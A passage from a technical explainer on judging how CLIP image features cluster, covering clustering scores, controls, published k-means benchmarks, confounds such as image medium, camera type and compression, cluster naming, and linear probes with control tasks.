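Three further scores compare the clusters with class labels. Clustering accuracy pairs each cluster with a different class, chooses the pairing $\pi$ that gets the most images right, and counts them:

$$\text{ACC} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\,y_i=\pi(c(i))\,\right]$$

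Here $y_i$ is the class of image $i$, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing quickly. Normalised mutual information measures how much knowing the cluster tells one about the class:

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(c;y)}{H(c)+H(y)}$$

where $H$ is entropy and $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the cluster reduces the entropy of the class. (Some software divides by a different average of the two entropies.) The adjusted Rand index counts pairs of images. Let $S$ be the number of pairs that share both a cluster and a class, $A$ the number that share a cluster, and $B$ the number that share a class. Then

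$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S-E}{\tfrac12(A+B)-E},\qquad E=\frac{AB}{n(n-1)/2}$$

$E$ is the value of $S$ that chance would produce, so random clusters score 0 on average.

These scores can differ for the same clustering. Suppose k-means with $k=3$ is run on 100 images each of dogs, cats and trucks, and it puts all the dogs and cats in one cluster and splits the trucks evenly between the other two. Accuracy is 50%, because the large cluster can be matched to dogs or cats but not both, and only one of the two truck clusters can be matched to trucks. NMI is 0.65 and ARI is 0.44. Despite the 50% accuracy, the clusters separate trucks from animals perfectly, but they are coarser than the labels for animals and finer for trucks.

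NMI has its own weakness, which is that it tends to increase with the number of clusters. If each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images is its own cluster, NMI is 0.40 even though nothing has been grouped, while ARI is 0.

### Choosing the number of clusters

Setting $k=10$ because CIFAR-10 has ten classes already uses the labels. This is normal in published benchmarks, but it assumes part of what a cluster plot is supposed to show. A stricter check is to try a range of values for $k$ and pick the one with the highest silhouette score.

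In *CAESAR*, Bacry, Devaux and Jardin (2026) did something similar with FINCH, an algorithm that links each point to its nearest neighbour, merges the resulting groups and repeats. This produces a series of divisions from fine to coarse, and they kept the one with the highest silhouette score. On frozen CLIP ViT-B/32 features, the chosen divisions matched the classes poorly, with an NMI of 32.5% on CIFAR-10, 24.3% on CIFAR-20 (20 broad categories) and 44.8% on STL-10, another set of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.

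The STL-10 figure probably arises because selecting $k$ by silhouette score gave two clusters, roughly animals and vehicles. Six of the ten classes are animals and four are vehicles, so a perfect split between them would have an NMI of 45.2%. On the same dataset with features from another encoder, Qwen3-VL-Embedding, Bacry and colleagues report an NMI of 44.7% and an accuracy of 20.0%. That accuracy is the maximum for two clusters, which can match at most two of ten equal classes. If both encoders did give two clusters, the strongest grouping in these features is real but coarser than the class labels people use to colour their plots. Plotting the silhouette score against $k$ would show this better than reporting only the best $k$, because a second peak near ten would indicate that the classes form groups within the larger ones.

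### Controls

Shuffling the labels and recomputing the scores shows the scores expected by chance. With ten clusters and ten equal classes, accuracy should fall to slightly above 10% and ARI to about 0. Shuffling tests only how well the clusters match the labels. It does not change the silhouette score of the k-means clusters, so the random-cloud baseline is also necessary.

Raw pixels are another useful baseline. A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 colour values, and k-means can run on these lists directly. Ships tend to appear against blue and deer against green or brown, so k-means may group some images by class without learned features. An untrained encoder with CLIP's architecture and random weights shows how much the architecture alone groups images. Training is responsible for the clusters only to the extent that CLIP's trained features outperform both baselines.

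Even a large margin would not show that the captions produced the clusters. *Graph Cut-guided Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Learning Image Embedding and Clustering* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also reports k-means results on features from MoCo v2, a contrastive method that learns from images without text. With a small ResNet-18 encoder, MoCo v2 reached 71.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.5% for CLIP ViT-L/14. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it reached 17.8%, compared with 54.1% for CLIP. The encoders differ in size and training data as well as method, so the gap can't all be attributed to language. But training on images alone is evidently enough for ten coarse classes to form rough groups.

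### Published scores on frozen CLIP features

Three papers report k-means scores on frozen CLIP features. *On the Provable Importance of Gradients for Language-assisted Image Clustering* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a ViT-B/32. *VLM4Cluster* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same architecture trained on LAION-400M, an open collection of image-text pairs. The third paper, by He and colleagues, uses a ViT-L/14 and 768-number vectors, the length of the projected embedding. All figures are percentages, in the order accuracy / NMI / ARI, but the third paper gives no ARI.

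| Dataset (classes) | ViT-B/32, Peng and colleagues | ViT-B/32 on LAION-400M, Hu and colleagues | ViT-L/14, He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (10) | 94.3 / 91.7 / 89.1 | 96.1 / 93.0 / 93.4 | |
| ImageNet-10 (10) | 98.2 / 96.9 / 96.1 | 96.0 / 94.2 / 93.3 | |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 74.2 / 70.3 / 61.6 | 73.5 / 74.8 / 63.6 | 83.5 / 84.1 |
| CIFAR-20 (20) | 45.5 / 49.9 / 28.3 | 48.6 / 59.2 / 35.6 | 46.9 / 49.4 |
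| CIFAR-100 (100) | | 52.7 / 69.1 / 39.1 | 52.8 / 66.8 |
| ImageNet-Dogs (15) | 38.1 / 39.8 / 20.1 | 60.3 / 64.0 / 48.1 | |
| DTD, textures (47) | 42.6 / 57.3 / 27.4 | 50.9 / 66.1 / 37.4 | |
| UCF-101, human actions (101) | 58.2 / 79.5 / 47.6 | 58.7 / 81.0 / 50.0 | |
| TinyImageNet (200) | | | 54.1 / 73.4 |
| ImageNet (1,000) | 38.9 / 72.3 / 27.1 | | 53.9 / 79.8 |

When the classes are a few very different objects, the clusters nearly match them. The clusters match dog breeds much less well, and how well depends heavily on the CLIP model. Accuracy is 38.1% with one ViT-B/32 and 60.3% with the other.

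Features can carry class information even when k-means scores are low. On ImageNet-Dogs, Peng and colleagues' zero-shot classifier scored 72.8%, while k-means scored 38.1% with the same encoder. The classifier was given the breeds' names, but these would not have helped if the image vectors carried no information about breed. The features may also form groups that k-means misses, because it works best on round clusters of similar size. Without changing the features, He and colleagues got 83.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with k-means and 95.4% with elastic net subspace clustering, which looks for groups that each lie near a flat subspace.

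Many papers report higher accuracy from methods that train something on top of CLIP. He and colleagues trained two small networks on the frozen features, without class labels, and reached 97.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 68.1% on CIFAR-20 and 67.5% on ImageNet. Peng and colleagues trained a classifier to pick relevant nouns from a dictionary, attached a blend of the nouns' text vectors to each image vector, and ran k-means on the result. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-Dogs from 38.1% to 81.2%. In Hu and colleagues' benchmark, the 13 methods that train further or use text scored between 85.0% and 94.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 73.5% for plain k-means.

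These scores describe new features, so they can't show that the original ones form clusters. For example, Bacry and colleagues' method trains a network to pull mutual nearest neighbours together and push other points apart, after which NMI on CIFAR-10 rises from 32.5% to 80.0%. Most of the neighbours must already have belonged to the same class, or the training would have mixed the classes up. This is evidence of local order in CLIP's features, but the network created the compact clusters.

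### Two opposite readings

Aravindan and colleagues judged most classes clearly separable in their CIFAR-10 plot, which used features from a ViT-L/14. In the same year, Peng and colleagues wrote that their own t-SNE plot of CLIP image features suffered from "remarkable overlapping". However, they plotted the test images of CIFAR-20, and their default model was the smaller ViT-B/32.

Judging by the k-means scores, the dataset seems to explain most of the difference. With ViT-L/14, accuracy falls from 83.5% on CIFAR-10 to 46.9% on CIFAR-20. Replacing Peng and colleagues' ViT-B/32 with ViT-L/14 adds about 9 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and hardly any on CIFAR-20, where NMI falls from 49.9% to 49.4%. These figures come from separate papers, whose procedures may differ slightly, but the drop between datasets is about four times the larger encoder's gain on CIFAR-10. The papers' different aims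 may also have affected their wording, since Peng and colleagues presented their plot as the baseline for a method that improves on it.

The main problem with CIFAR-20 is that its categories often group objects oddly, not how many categories there are. K-means matches the 100 narrower classes of CIFAR-100 better, at 52.8% accuracy with ViT-L/14, even though the images are the same. One CIFAR-20 vehicle category includes buses and trains, while another includes streetcars, tanks and lawn mowers. It is reasonable for an encoder to place a streetcar near a bus, but a plot coloured by these categories will show this as overlap.

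## Finding out what the clusters group by

Clusters can match the class labels even if they formed because of something else. If every ship in a collection floats on blue water and every deer stands on green grass, grouping by object and grouping by background produce identical clusters, and clustering accuracy is 100% either way. Telling the two apart requires more labels for the same images, or images in which object and background vary independently.

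### Cats and dogs, photographs and drawings

A made-up example with three-dimensional features shows how far clusters and class information can come apart. Suppose that an encoder produces only four vectors, each of length 1:

| Image | Vector |
|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat | (0.1, 0.9, 0.424) |
| Photograph of a dog | (-0.1, 0.9, 0.424) |
| Drawing of a cat | (0.1, -0.9, 0.424) |
| Drawing of a dog | (-0.1, -0.9, 0.424) |

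The first number depends only on the animal and the second only on the medium. The third is the same for every image and brings the length to 1.

Suppose there are 100 images of each kind and k-means runs with $k=2$. If the clusters divide the images by medium, each image is 0.1 from its cluster's average, so the sum of squared distances is $400 \times 0.1^2 = 4$. If they divide the images by animal, each image is 0.9 away and the sum is 324. K-means minimizes this sum, so it separates photographs from drawings. Each cluster is then half cats and half dogs, so accuracy against the animal labels is 50%, the same as guessing, and NMI is 0. The silhouette score is 0.94 for grouping by medium and 0.10 for grouping by animal.

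The features still contain enough information to tell cats from dogs, since a linear classifier that checks only whether the first number is positive gets all 400 images right. But the animal accounts for much less of the distance between images than the medium does.

Now suppose the collection contains only photographs of cats and drawings of dogs. With the same encoder, k-means still separates photographs from drawings, and the clusters now also match the animals perfectly. Someone who coloured a plot of these features by animal would see two pure, well-separated clusters and could easily conclude that the encoder groups images by animal.

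### Counting labels in each cluster

The quickest check is a cross-tabulation, which counts how many images in each cluster have each combination of labels. For all 400 images in the example, it looks like this:

| | Cat photographs | Dog photographs | Cat drawings | Dog drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Cluster 2 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

In the lopsided collection, the two middle columns would be empty, so the table could not show whether the clusters group images by animal or by medium. Adding even a few images of the missing kinds would show which. A drawing of a cat has a squared distance of 0.04 from the drawings of dogs and 3.24 from the photographs of cats, so it joins the cluster that had looked like "dogs".

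Another option is to hold one factor fixed. K-means on the 200 photographs alone separates cats from dogs perfectly, because the medium no longer contributes to the distances between images. With real features, the clusters might instead reflect some other difference, such as pose or background.

Varying $k$ can also reveal a grouping that sits inside a stronger one. With $k=3$, k-means divides either the photographs or the drawings by animal, and with $k=4$ every kind of image has its own cluster:

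| $k$ | NMI with animal | NMI with medium |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Since NMI tends to rise with the number of clusters anyway, each value needs a comparison with shuffled labels.

### The same scene through two cameras

Some of the most useful labels describe something other than an image's content. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr with the camera data stored in the files. They then checked how often an image's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera, smartphone or not. The figure was 70.0% with a CLIP ViT-L/14 and 54.1% with DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images without text. A t-SNE plot of the CLIP features, coloured by camera type, showed patches dominated by one type.

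This alone doesn't show that CLIP groups images by camera. People may photograph different things with phones than with older cameras, so the neighbours could share a subject. Ramos and colleagues therefore took 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair shows the same object or scene from the same angle, taken once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera.

They used one photograph of a pair as a query and searched for its partner among photographs of other scenes. Some encoders ranked the partner first almost every time when the other photographs came from the partner's type of camera, but the success rate of such an encoder could drop below 85% when they came from the query's type. In the failed searches, a photograph of a different scene taken with the query's type of camera was closer to the query than its partner was. Every encoder did worse in this second condition,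 and the ones trained to match images with text, such as CLIP, showed the largest differences. Both photographs in a pair show the same subject, so the subject can't explain the drop.

Ramos and colleagues also crossed object class with JPEG compression, which is easier because anyone can re-save an image at a different quality. They classified each test image by the labels of its nearest neighbours. In one condition, images of the correct class had the same JPEG quality as the test image, and all others had a different quality. The other condition reversed this. If only class affected the distances, accuracy would be the same in both conditions. It differed considerably for CLIP-style models, while models trained on images alone were the least sensitive to compression.

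When the JPEG qualities were mixed at random, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal, so an ordinary benchmark would barely show the effect. But if most of the images in one class were heavily compressed, the clusters could group images by compression.

Captions seldom mention compression or camera type, so they are unlikely to have taught CLIP to group images this way. Ramos and colleagues suspect the cause is that CLIP's training lacks the heavy cropping and recolouring that image-only methods use to teach an encoder to ignore those changes. When they trained a CLIP-style model with such changes, its features carried less information about processing and cameras. They can't be sure that this explains the large published models, whose training data are often private.

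### Dogs vs Cats

Most people would discard information about camera type as a nuisance. Style, pose and background are harder to dismiss because a general-purpose encoder should represent them. Herzog and Wang argue that this content accounts for much of what other researchers consider a defect in CLIP's image-to-image distances.

Their simplest experiment uses Dogs vs Cats, an old dataset that is very easy for modern models. The task is retrieval, which means ranking all the images by similarity to a query. The measure is mean average precision, which is 100 if every image of the right class ranks above every other image. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 99.3 with text as the query and 87.1 with an image as the query.

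Herzog and Wang attribute the lower score to the ambiguity of the query. The word "cat" specifies what the user wants, but a photograph of a cat on a sofa could be a request for cats, sofas or indoor scenes. Another possible explanation is that CLIP's loss never compares two images, but the DINO models' scores count against it. DINOv2, which is trained without text, scored 81.8, and its successor DINOv3 scored 84.3.

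In the made-up example, a photograph of a cat has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with each photograph of a dog and -0.62 with each drawing of a cat. Using that photograph to retrieve cats scores about 80, because all the dog photographs rank above the cat drawings. A text vector along the first axis would score 100. Both searches use the same features, from which the animal can be identified perfectly.

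If ambiguity is the problem, more example images should help, because what they have in common narrows down what the user means. On Dogs vs Cats, CLIP classified 84.2% of images correctly with one labelled image per class and 99.7% with sixteen. DINOv2 improved from 76.2% to 97.3%.

Herzog and Wang found that classes overlap by nearly the same amount in SigLIP and SigLIP2. This also fits this explanation, since SigLIP2's image-to-image objective did not remove the spread within classes.

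### Choosing the axes before clustering

If irrelevant differences dominate the distances, one can keep only the directions of interest and measure again. Let the columns of a matrix $B$ be the chosen directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The new vector is

$$u' = \frac{BB^\top u}{\lVert BB^\top u\rVert}$$

Keeping only the first and third axes of the example reduces the four vectors to two, (0.229, 0, 0.973) for cats and (-0.229, 0, 0.973) for dogs. K-means with $k=2$ now separates the animals perfectly.

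Herzog and Wang used text to choose the directions. They passed "a photo of x" through the text encoder for every ImageNet class name and ran principal component analysis on the results. They kept the largest components, half as many as the space has dimensions, and projected the image features onto them. With CLIP ViT-L/14, average retrieval over 13 datasets rose from 53.7 to 61.3. The projection used the same ImageNet names for every dataset, including the datasets of cars and aircraft.

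The same projection lowered the scores for retrieving driving scenes by weather (2.3 points) and time of day (1.0 point). It makes distances depend more on the main object and less on everything else, so it doesn't improve them in general.

Few-shot classification results also fit this account. When CLIP classified images by comparing them with one labelled image per class, the projection raised its average accuracy over 11 datasets from 43.4% to 50.7%. With sixteen images per class, the gain shrank from 7.3 points to 4.0. Linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that gives less weight to directions in which images of the same class vary, scored 79.5% without the projection and 79.6% with it, also with sixteen images per class. Class names therefore added almost nothing once a classifier could learn the relevant directions from the images.

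A better match after projection shows that class differences exist along the chosen axes, but not that the original clusters followed class, because the analyst picked axes that favour class. The result also depends on which images are used to compute the axes. In the lopsided collection of cat photographs and dog drawings, the difference between the average photograph and the average drawing is (0.2, 1.8, 0). Removing this direction to eliminate the difference in medium would put all the images on the same point, so the difference between cats and dogs would disappear too. With all four kinds of image in equal numbers, the difference between the averages is (0, 1.8, 0), and removing it leaves the difference between cats and dogs intact.

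### The case for misaligned distances

In *Cross the Gap*, Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) think something is wrong with CLIP's image-to-image distances. They tested this by turning image queries into text queries. For each query image, they kept both encoders frozen and adjusted an artificial word $v^*$ until the text vector of "a photo of $v^*$" was close to the image's vector. They then searched the images with the text vector.

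Textual inversion, which derives a text vector entirely from an image vector, raised the average retrieval score over 15 datasets from 52.0 to 55.3 with CLIP ViT-L/14. The text vector cannot contain any information about the picture that the image vector lacks. Mistretta and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from comparing images with text, as CLIP does in training.

They backed this up with three controls. In zero-shot classification, which already compares images with text, replacing the images with the same inverted vectors lowered average accuracy from 72.2% to 68.4%. On SLIP, a variant of CLIP with an added image-to-image loss, inversion raised the average only from 35.1 to 35.3. After they fine-tuned a smaller CLIP at a temperature of 1, which closed the modality gap, inversion lowered the retrieval score from 27.0 to 24.2. When they did the same fine-tuning at CLIP's usual temperature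 of 0.01, inversion still raised the score by 0.9 points.

Herzog and Wang explain the gain differently. An artificial word has little room for detail, so inversion reduces an image to roughly the single word that describes it best, and that word often matches the class label. Their projection does something similar without leaving the image vectors, and it helps more. These are their averages over 13 datasets:

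| Model | Original image vectors | Textual inversion | Projection onto class-name axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 41.6 | 42.9 | 49.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 53.7 | 57.0 | 61.3 |
| SigLIP | 57.2 | 60.0 | 62.8 |
| SLIP ViT-B/16 | 35.6 | 35.7 | 39.4 |
| SigLIP2 | 58.6 | | 64.4 |

In Herzog and Wang's results, the projection beats inversion on every dataset with every model except for SigLIP on photographs of Paris landmarks (78.4 against 79.1), although they write that it wins in every case. The projection also helps SigLIP and SigLIP2 about equally, which is hard to explain if it works by repairing damage from a missing image-to-image loss.

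The drop in zero-shot accuracy is compatible with either account. A zero-shot classifier already compares images along the directions of class names, so inversion has little left to filter out and can only lose detail. The SLIP result is harder to reconcile with Herzog and Wang's account. If inversion works by reducing images to a word, it should have helped SLIP too, as the projection did. SLIP may be too weak a model for the comparison, since it scores 4.9 on a dataset of car models where the smallest CLIP scores about 25, and its text encoder may produce poor artificial words. Testing this would require a stronger model of the same kind.

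The projection results suggest that most of the retrieval gap comes from content other than the class, but they don't rule out some misalignment. Under either explanation, distances between CLIP's image vectors reflect much more than object class, so clusters based on them may too.

### Medium, source and AI generation

Images that weren't selected by class easily form clusters based on other things. In *MixAtlas*, Wen, Salekin and colleagues (2026) ran k-means with $k=10$ on CLIP ViT-L/14 vectors of the images in a large training collection. Several clusters had recognisable subjects, such as landscapes, sports and architecture. Others seemed to group images by medium or by how they were made: artistic and stylised images, charts and diagrams, and close-up photography. Two clusters consisted mainly of stock photographs, one from Alamy and the other from Shutterstock.

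Clusters do not always separate images by source, though. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, mixed images from three large web collections and clustered their DINOv2 features after reducing them to 20 dimensions. With three clusters, accuracy against the source labels was 47%, compared with 33% for guessing, and NMI was 6.6%. They then varied the number of clusters from 2 to 10 in case each source contained several smaller groups, but NMI never exceeded 9.0%. A linear classifier on the same encoder's features identified the source of 67% of the images.

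The classifier and k-means differed even more sharply in telling original images from copies enlarged by a super-resolution model. The classifier was right 77% of the time, while k-means stayed at chance, 50%. As with the cats and dogs, the features contained the difference, but it was too small to determine the clusters.

Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that clustering measures differences in content more reliably than a classifier does, because it is mostly unaffected by technical traces that a classifier would exploit. This is plausible for DINOv2, which is trained to ignore changes of scale and cropping. It is less safe for CLIP, given the camera and JPEG results of Ramos and colleagues. K-means groups images by whichever differences contribute most to the distances between them, whether or not those differences concern content. Which differences contribute most depends on both the encoder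 and the images in the collection.

Paintings are another example. Asperti (2026) reports in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* that human and AI-generated paintings largely separate along the first two principal components of their CLIP vectors, without any training to tell them apart. One of his plots combines generated paintings from 19 systems with works from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. Museum scans and generated images also differ in how the files were produced, which might explain part of the separation. But the separation persisted when Asperti removed colour, cropped the images or greatly reduced their resolution, and it also appeared in a different pair of collections. Simple image statistics explained only a small part of it. Statistics that describe texture at several scales explained more, but left much of it unexplained.

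Asperti also altered four AI-generated paintings to move their vectors along the first component. The changes were almost invisible, with no pixel changing by more than 5% of the brightness range, yet the paintings moved by 0.21 to 0.40 on an axis where the four had originally spanned only 0.48. He takes this as evidence that CLIP relies on visual information that people can't easily perceive. But an optimiser can often find tiny changes that move a network's features in a chosen direction, even when that direction corresponds to something obvious. To support his conclusion, he would have to show that moving an image just as far along, say, a cat-dog direction requires a more visible change.

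These components also depend on the particular mixture of images and, as Asperti notes, are not general axes of CLIP's space. If the collection also contained photographs of trucks, the largest component might separate paintings from photographs instead.

The safest way to study AI generation is to hold the content fixed. In *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026) first extended an existing collection of real photographs and generated counterparts. They found that its photographs were mostly outdoor scenes and often too bright, which a model could have used to separate them from the generated images. They therefore built a new collection from more varied photographs, had a language model describe each one, and gave the descriptions to four image generators.

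They trained linear classifiers on CLIP features of these matched images and looked for text descriptions that correlated with the classifiers' scores. Images that scored as more synthetic tended to look cleaner, more carefully composed and more polished. The descriptions differed strongly between training collections, and classifiers often failed on images from a different family of generators. "AI-generated" therefore doesn't seem to correspond to one fixed property in CLIP's features. A cluster of generated images may reflect a polished look in one collection and something else in another.

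### Naming a cluster

K-means only numbers the clusters, so a person or a captioning model has to name them. Wen and colleagues had annotators look at a small random sample from each cluster and name the cluster after the sample's dominant content. Wulff, Lanza and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, clustered the internal vectors of GR00T N1.5, a model that controls robots. They had a vision-language model summarise each of the five examples nearest a cluster's centre in one sentence, then merge the five sentences into a single label. To evaluate a label, they measured its CLIP similarity with video frames from the cluster's examples.

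Both procedures can produce a name that fits every image without identifying what formed the cluster. In the lopsided collection, an annotator might name one cluster "cats" and the other "dogs". Both names would be correct for every image, and CLIP would probably score them highly, even though medium caused the split. The examples nearest a cluster's centre can also mislead, because they are unusually alike and may share details that the rest of the cluster lacks.

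The stock-photo clusters illustrate the difficulty. Agencies often print a watermark across their preview images, so a cluster of Alamy pictures could have formed around the watermark, a style of commercial photography, or the subjects Alamy supplies. The label "stock photo" fits all three cases. Removing the watermarks and reassigning the images to clusters would help separate these possibilities, as would adding the same watermark to ordinary holiday photos.

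A name also needs testing on images outside the cluster. If "sports" is a good name for a cluster, most sports pictures in the collection should be in it, and most pictures outside it should not show sports. The test should exclude the images used to choose the name, and the person labelling the images shouldn't know which cluster each one belongs to. Other plausible names should be tested the same way. "Outdoor crowds" might fit the cluster just as well, and checking whether it contains pictures of indoor table tennis or outdoor concerts would show which name is better.

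Saleknia and Sabokrou partly tested what the clusters group by, using three web collections. They looked at images whose cluster matched their source and noticed a theme for each collection: people and indoor scenes, commercial product pictures, or outdoor views. They then used CLIP to match such images with short descriptions of the three themes. Between 84% and 86% of the images from each collection matched the expected theme. But they wrote the descriptions after looking at correctly clustered images, and tested only such images. The misplaced images would have been more informative. If photographs of people from the "outdoor" collection had ended up in the cluster of people and indoor scenes, that would have been better evidence that the cluster followed the subject rather than the source.

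## Reading concepts out with linear probes

A concept that k-means misses may still be readable from the frozen features. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a linear classifier they train on those features to predict one chosen concept.

### Training a probe

The first decision is which vector to probe. A probe on the projected embedding uses the same image information as CLIP's matching step, while a probe on the pooled output can also use directions that the projection deletes. Researchers often probe the vector before the projection, as *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) does for encoders trained with a contrastive loss and *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) does for CLIP ViT-B/16. Probes on earlier layers can show where in the network a concept becomes readable.

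The standard probe is logistic regression. Write $h_i$ for the feature vector of image $i$ and $y_i$ for its label, which can take $K$ values. The probe has a weight vector $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ for each value, and it gives value $k$ the probability

$$p_k(h) = \frac{e^{w_k\cdot h + b_k}}{\sum_m e^{w_m\cdot h + b_m}}$$

Training picks the weights and offsets that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{y_i}(h_i) + \lambda\sum_k \lVert w_k\rVert^2$$

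The first term is small when the right labels get high probabilities, and the second penalises large weights. The penalty matters because the vectors have so many dimensions. With 768, a linear classifier can fit any yes-or-no labelling of 769 typical images, even a random one, so high accuracy on the training images doesn't show that the features encode the concept. The researcher should choose $\lambda$ by accuracy on a separate validation set and report accuracy on a test set used neither to train the probe nor to choose $\lambda$.

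Related images have to all go in either the training set or the test set. If a photograph is in the training set and a crop of it is in the test set, the probe can classify the crop correctly by matching it to the photograph. The same problem arises with frames from one video or several pictures of one object.

Repeated runs measure only the variation caused by what changes between them. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* uses four encoders trained from different random seeds in each setting, with five probes on each. It averages the five probe results for each encoder and computes its confidence interval from the four averages rather than the 20 runs, because probes on the same encoder all depend on how that encoder turned out. A published CLIP model is a single encoder, so repeating the probe can't show how much the result would vary if someone trained CLIP again.

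An ordinary test set can also share a bias with the training set. In the collection of cat photographs and dog drawings, a probe for "cat" would learn mostly to recognise photographs and still score 100%. One can catch this by holding out whole combinations of concepts, here drawings of cats and photographs of dogs, and testing only on those.

### Clusters and linear readouts

Tight, well-separated classes are always linearly readable. To see why, assign each image to the class whose average vector $\mu_k$ is nearest. The squared distance is

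$$\lVert h-\mu_k\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 - 2\,\mu_k\cdot h + \lVert \mu_k\rVert^2$$

The term $\lVert h\rVert^2$ is the same for every class, so the nearest average belongs to the class with the highest value of

$$\mu_k\cdot h - \tfrac12\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2$$

Assigning each image to the class with the nearest average feature vector is a linear classifier. Class $k$, with average $\mu_k$, has weights $\mu_k$ and offset $-\tfrac12\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2$. If every image lies within a distance $r$ of its own class average, and the averages are more than $2r$ apart, then every image is more than $r$ from the other averages and the classifier makes no mistakes.

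Two classes can be linearly separable even when k-means doesn't recover them. Suppose the features of images in class A lie along the line $(t,\ t+0.5)$ and those of images in class B along the parallel line $(t,\ t-0.5)$, with $t$ spread evenly from -5 to 5. K-means with $k=2$ cuts across both lines, so each cluster gets about half of each class. Assigning each image to the nearer class average, (0, 0.5) or (0, -0.5), gets only 55% right, because the result depends only on whether the second number is positive. But the second number minus the first is 0.5 for every image in A and -0.5 for every image in B, so a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly.

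Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) can find such directions. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the images around their class averages, which LDA assumes to be the same for every class. Its weights and offsets are

$$w_k = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_k,\qquad b_k = -\tfrac12\,\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$$

This is equivalent to rescaling the features until the spread within classes is the same in every direction, and then picking the nearest average.

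Herzog and Wang compared the two classifiers on frozen image features from a CLIP ViT-B/16, without text. These are average accuracies over 11 datasets, in per cent, for different numbers of labelled images per class.

| Encoder | Classifier | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Class averages | 43.4 | 55.3 | 63.8 | 69.6 | 73.5 |
| CLIP | LDA | 2.3 | 60.0 | 69.8 | 76.1 | 79.5 |
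| SigLIP | Class averages | 57.3 | 68.6 | 76.3 | 80.5 | 82.5 |
| SigLIP | LDA | 2.3 | 71.0 | 79.0 | 83.3 | 85.3 |
| DINOv2 | Class averages | 59.6 | 67.1 | 71.8 | 76.0 | 78.2 |
| DINOv2 | LDA | 2.3 | 69.2 | 75.3 | 80.3 | 83.3 |

With sixteen images per class, LDA scores 6.0 points higher than assigning each image to the nearest class average, using the same CLIP vectors. Some class information can therefore be read linearly but not from distances to the class averages. DINOv2, which is trained without text, has a similar gap of 5.1 points, so the gap doesn't come only from CLIP's loss. With one image per class there is no spread within classes to measure, and LDA does little better than guessing.

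Accuracy is still rising at sixteen images, so a linear classifier could exceed 79.5% with more labels. Accuracy also depends heavily on the encoder. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 86.2% on the standard benchmark of 11 datasets for a linear probe on DINOv3 with sixteen images per class, also without text.

### Random labels

A probe with high accuracy may have learned the task from its training labels instead of finding the concept in the features. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this using ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, then created a control task by giving each distinct word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The random tags follow no grammatical rule, so a probe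 can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The network's extra 0.1 points on the real task could easily come from its greater capacity to memorise. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

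The control also changed which of ELMo's layers looked better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read from it.

This control depends on words recurring, but most photographs appear only once. If labels are shuffled image by image, no probe can predict the shuffled labels of new images, however much it can memorise, unless related images have leaked between the training and test sets. Two papers on generative vision-language models use controls of this kind. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) shuffles the correct labels, and *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each test question a random answer. Poor accuracy on such a control suggests there is no leakage, but it is a weak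 test of the probe's capacity.

To test a probe's capacity, random labels must be assigned to groups that occur in both the training and test sets. For a probe that separates animals from vehicles, one could randomly label each narrow class, such as beaver or bus, as "animal" or "vehicle". If the probe predicts these labels nearly as well as the real ones, it may be identifying each narrow class and giving the label it memorized for that class. Testing it on animal and vehicle classes left out of training would show whether it has learned anything more general.

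A second kind of control tests whether a probe is relying on a nuisance variable that predicts the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an internal state of a language model leads to a successful answer when copied into another run. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success. All 50 probes in its main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. With images, one could shuffle "cat" and "dog" among photographs from the same type of camera, and a probe that detects only camera type would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

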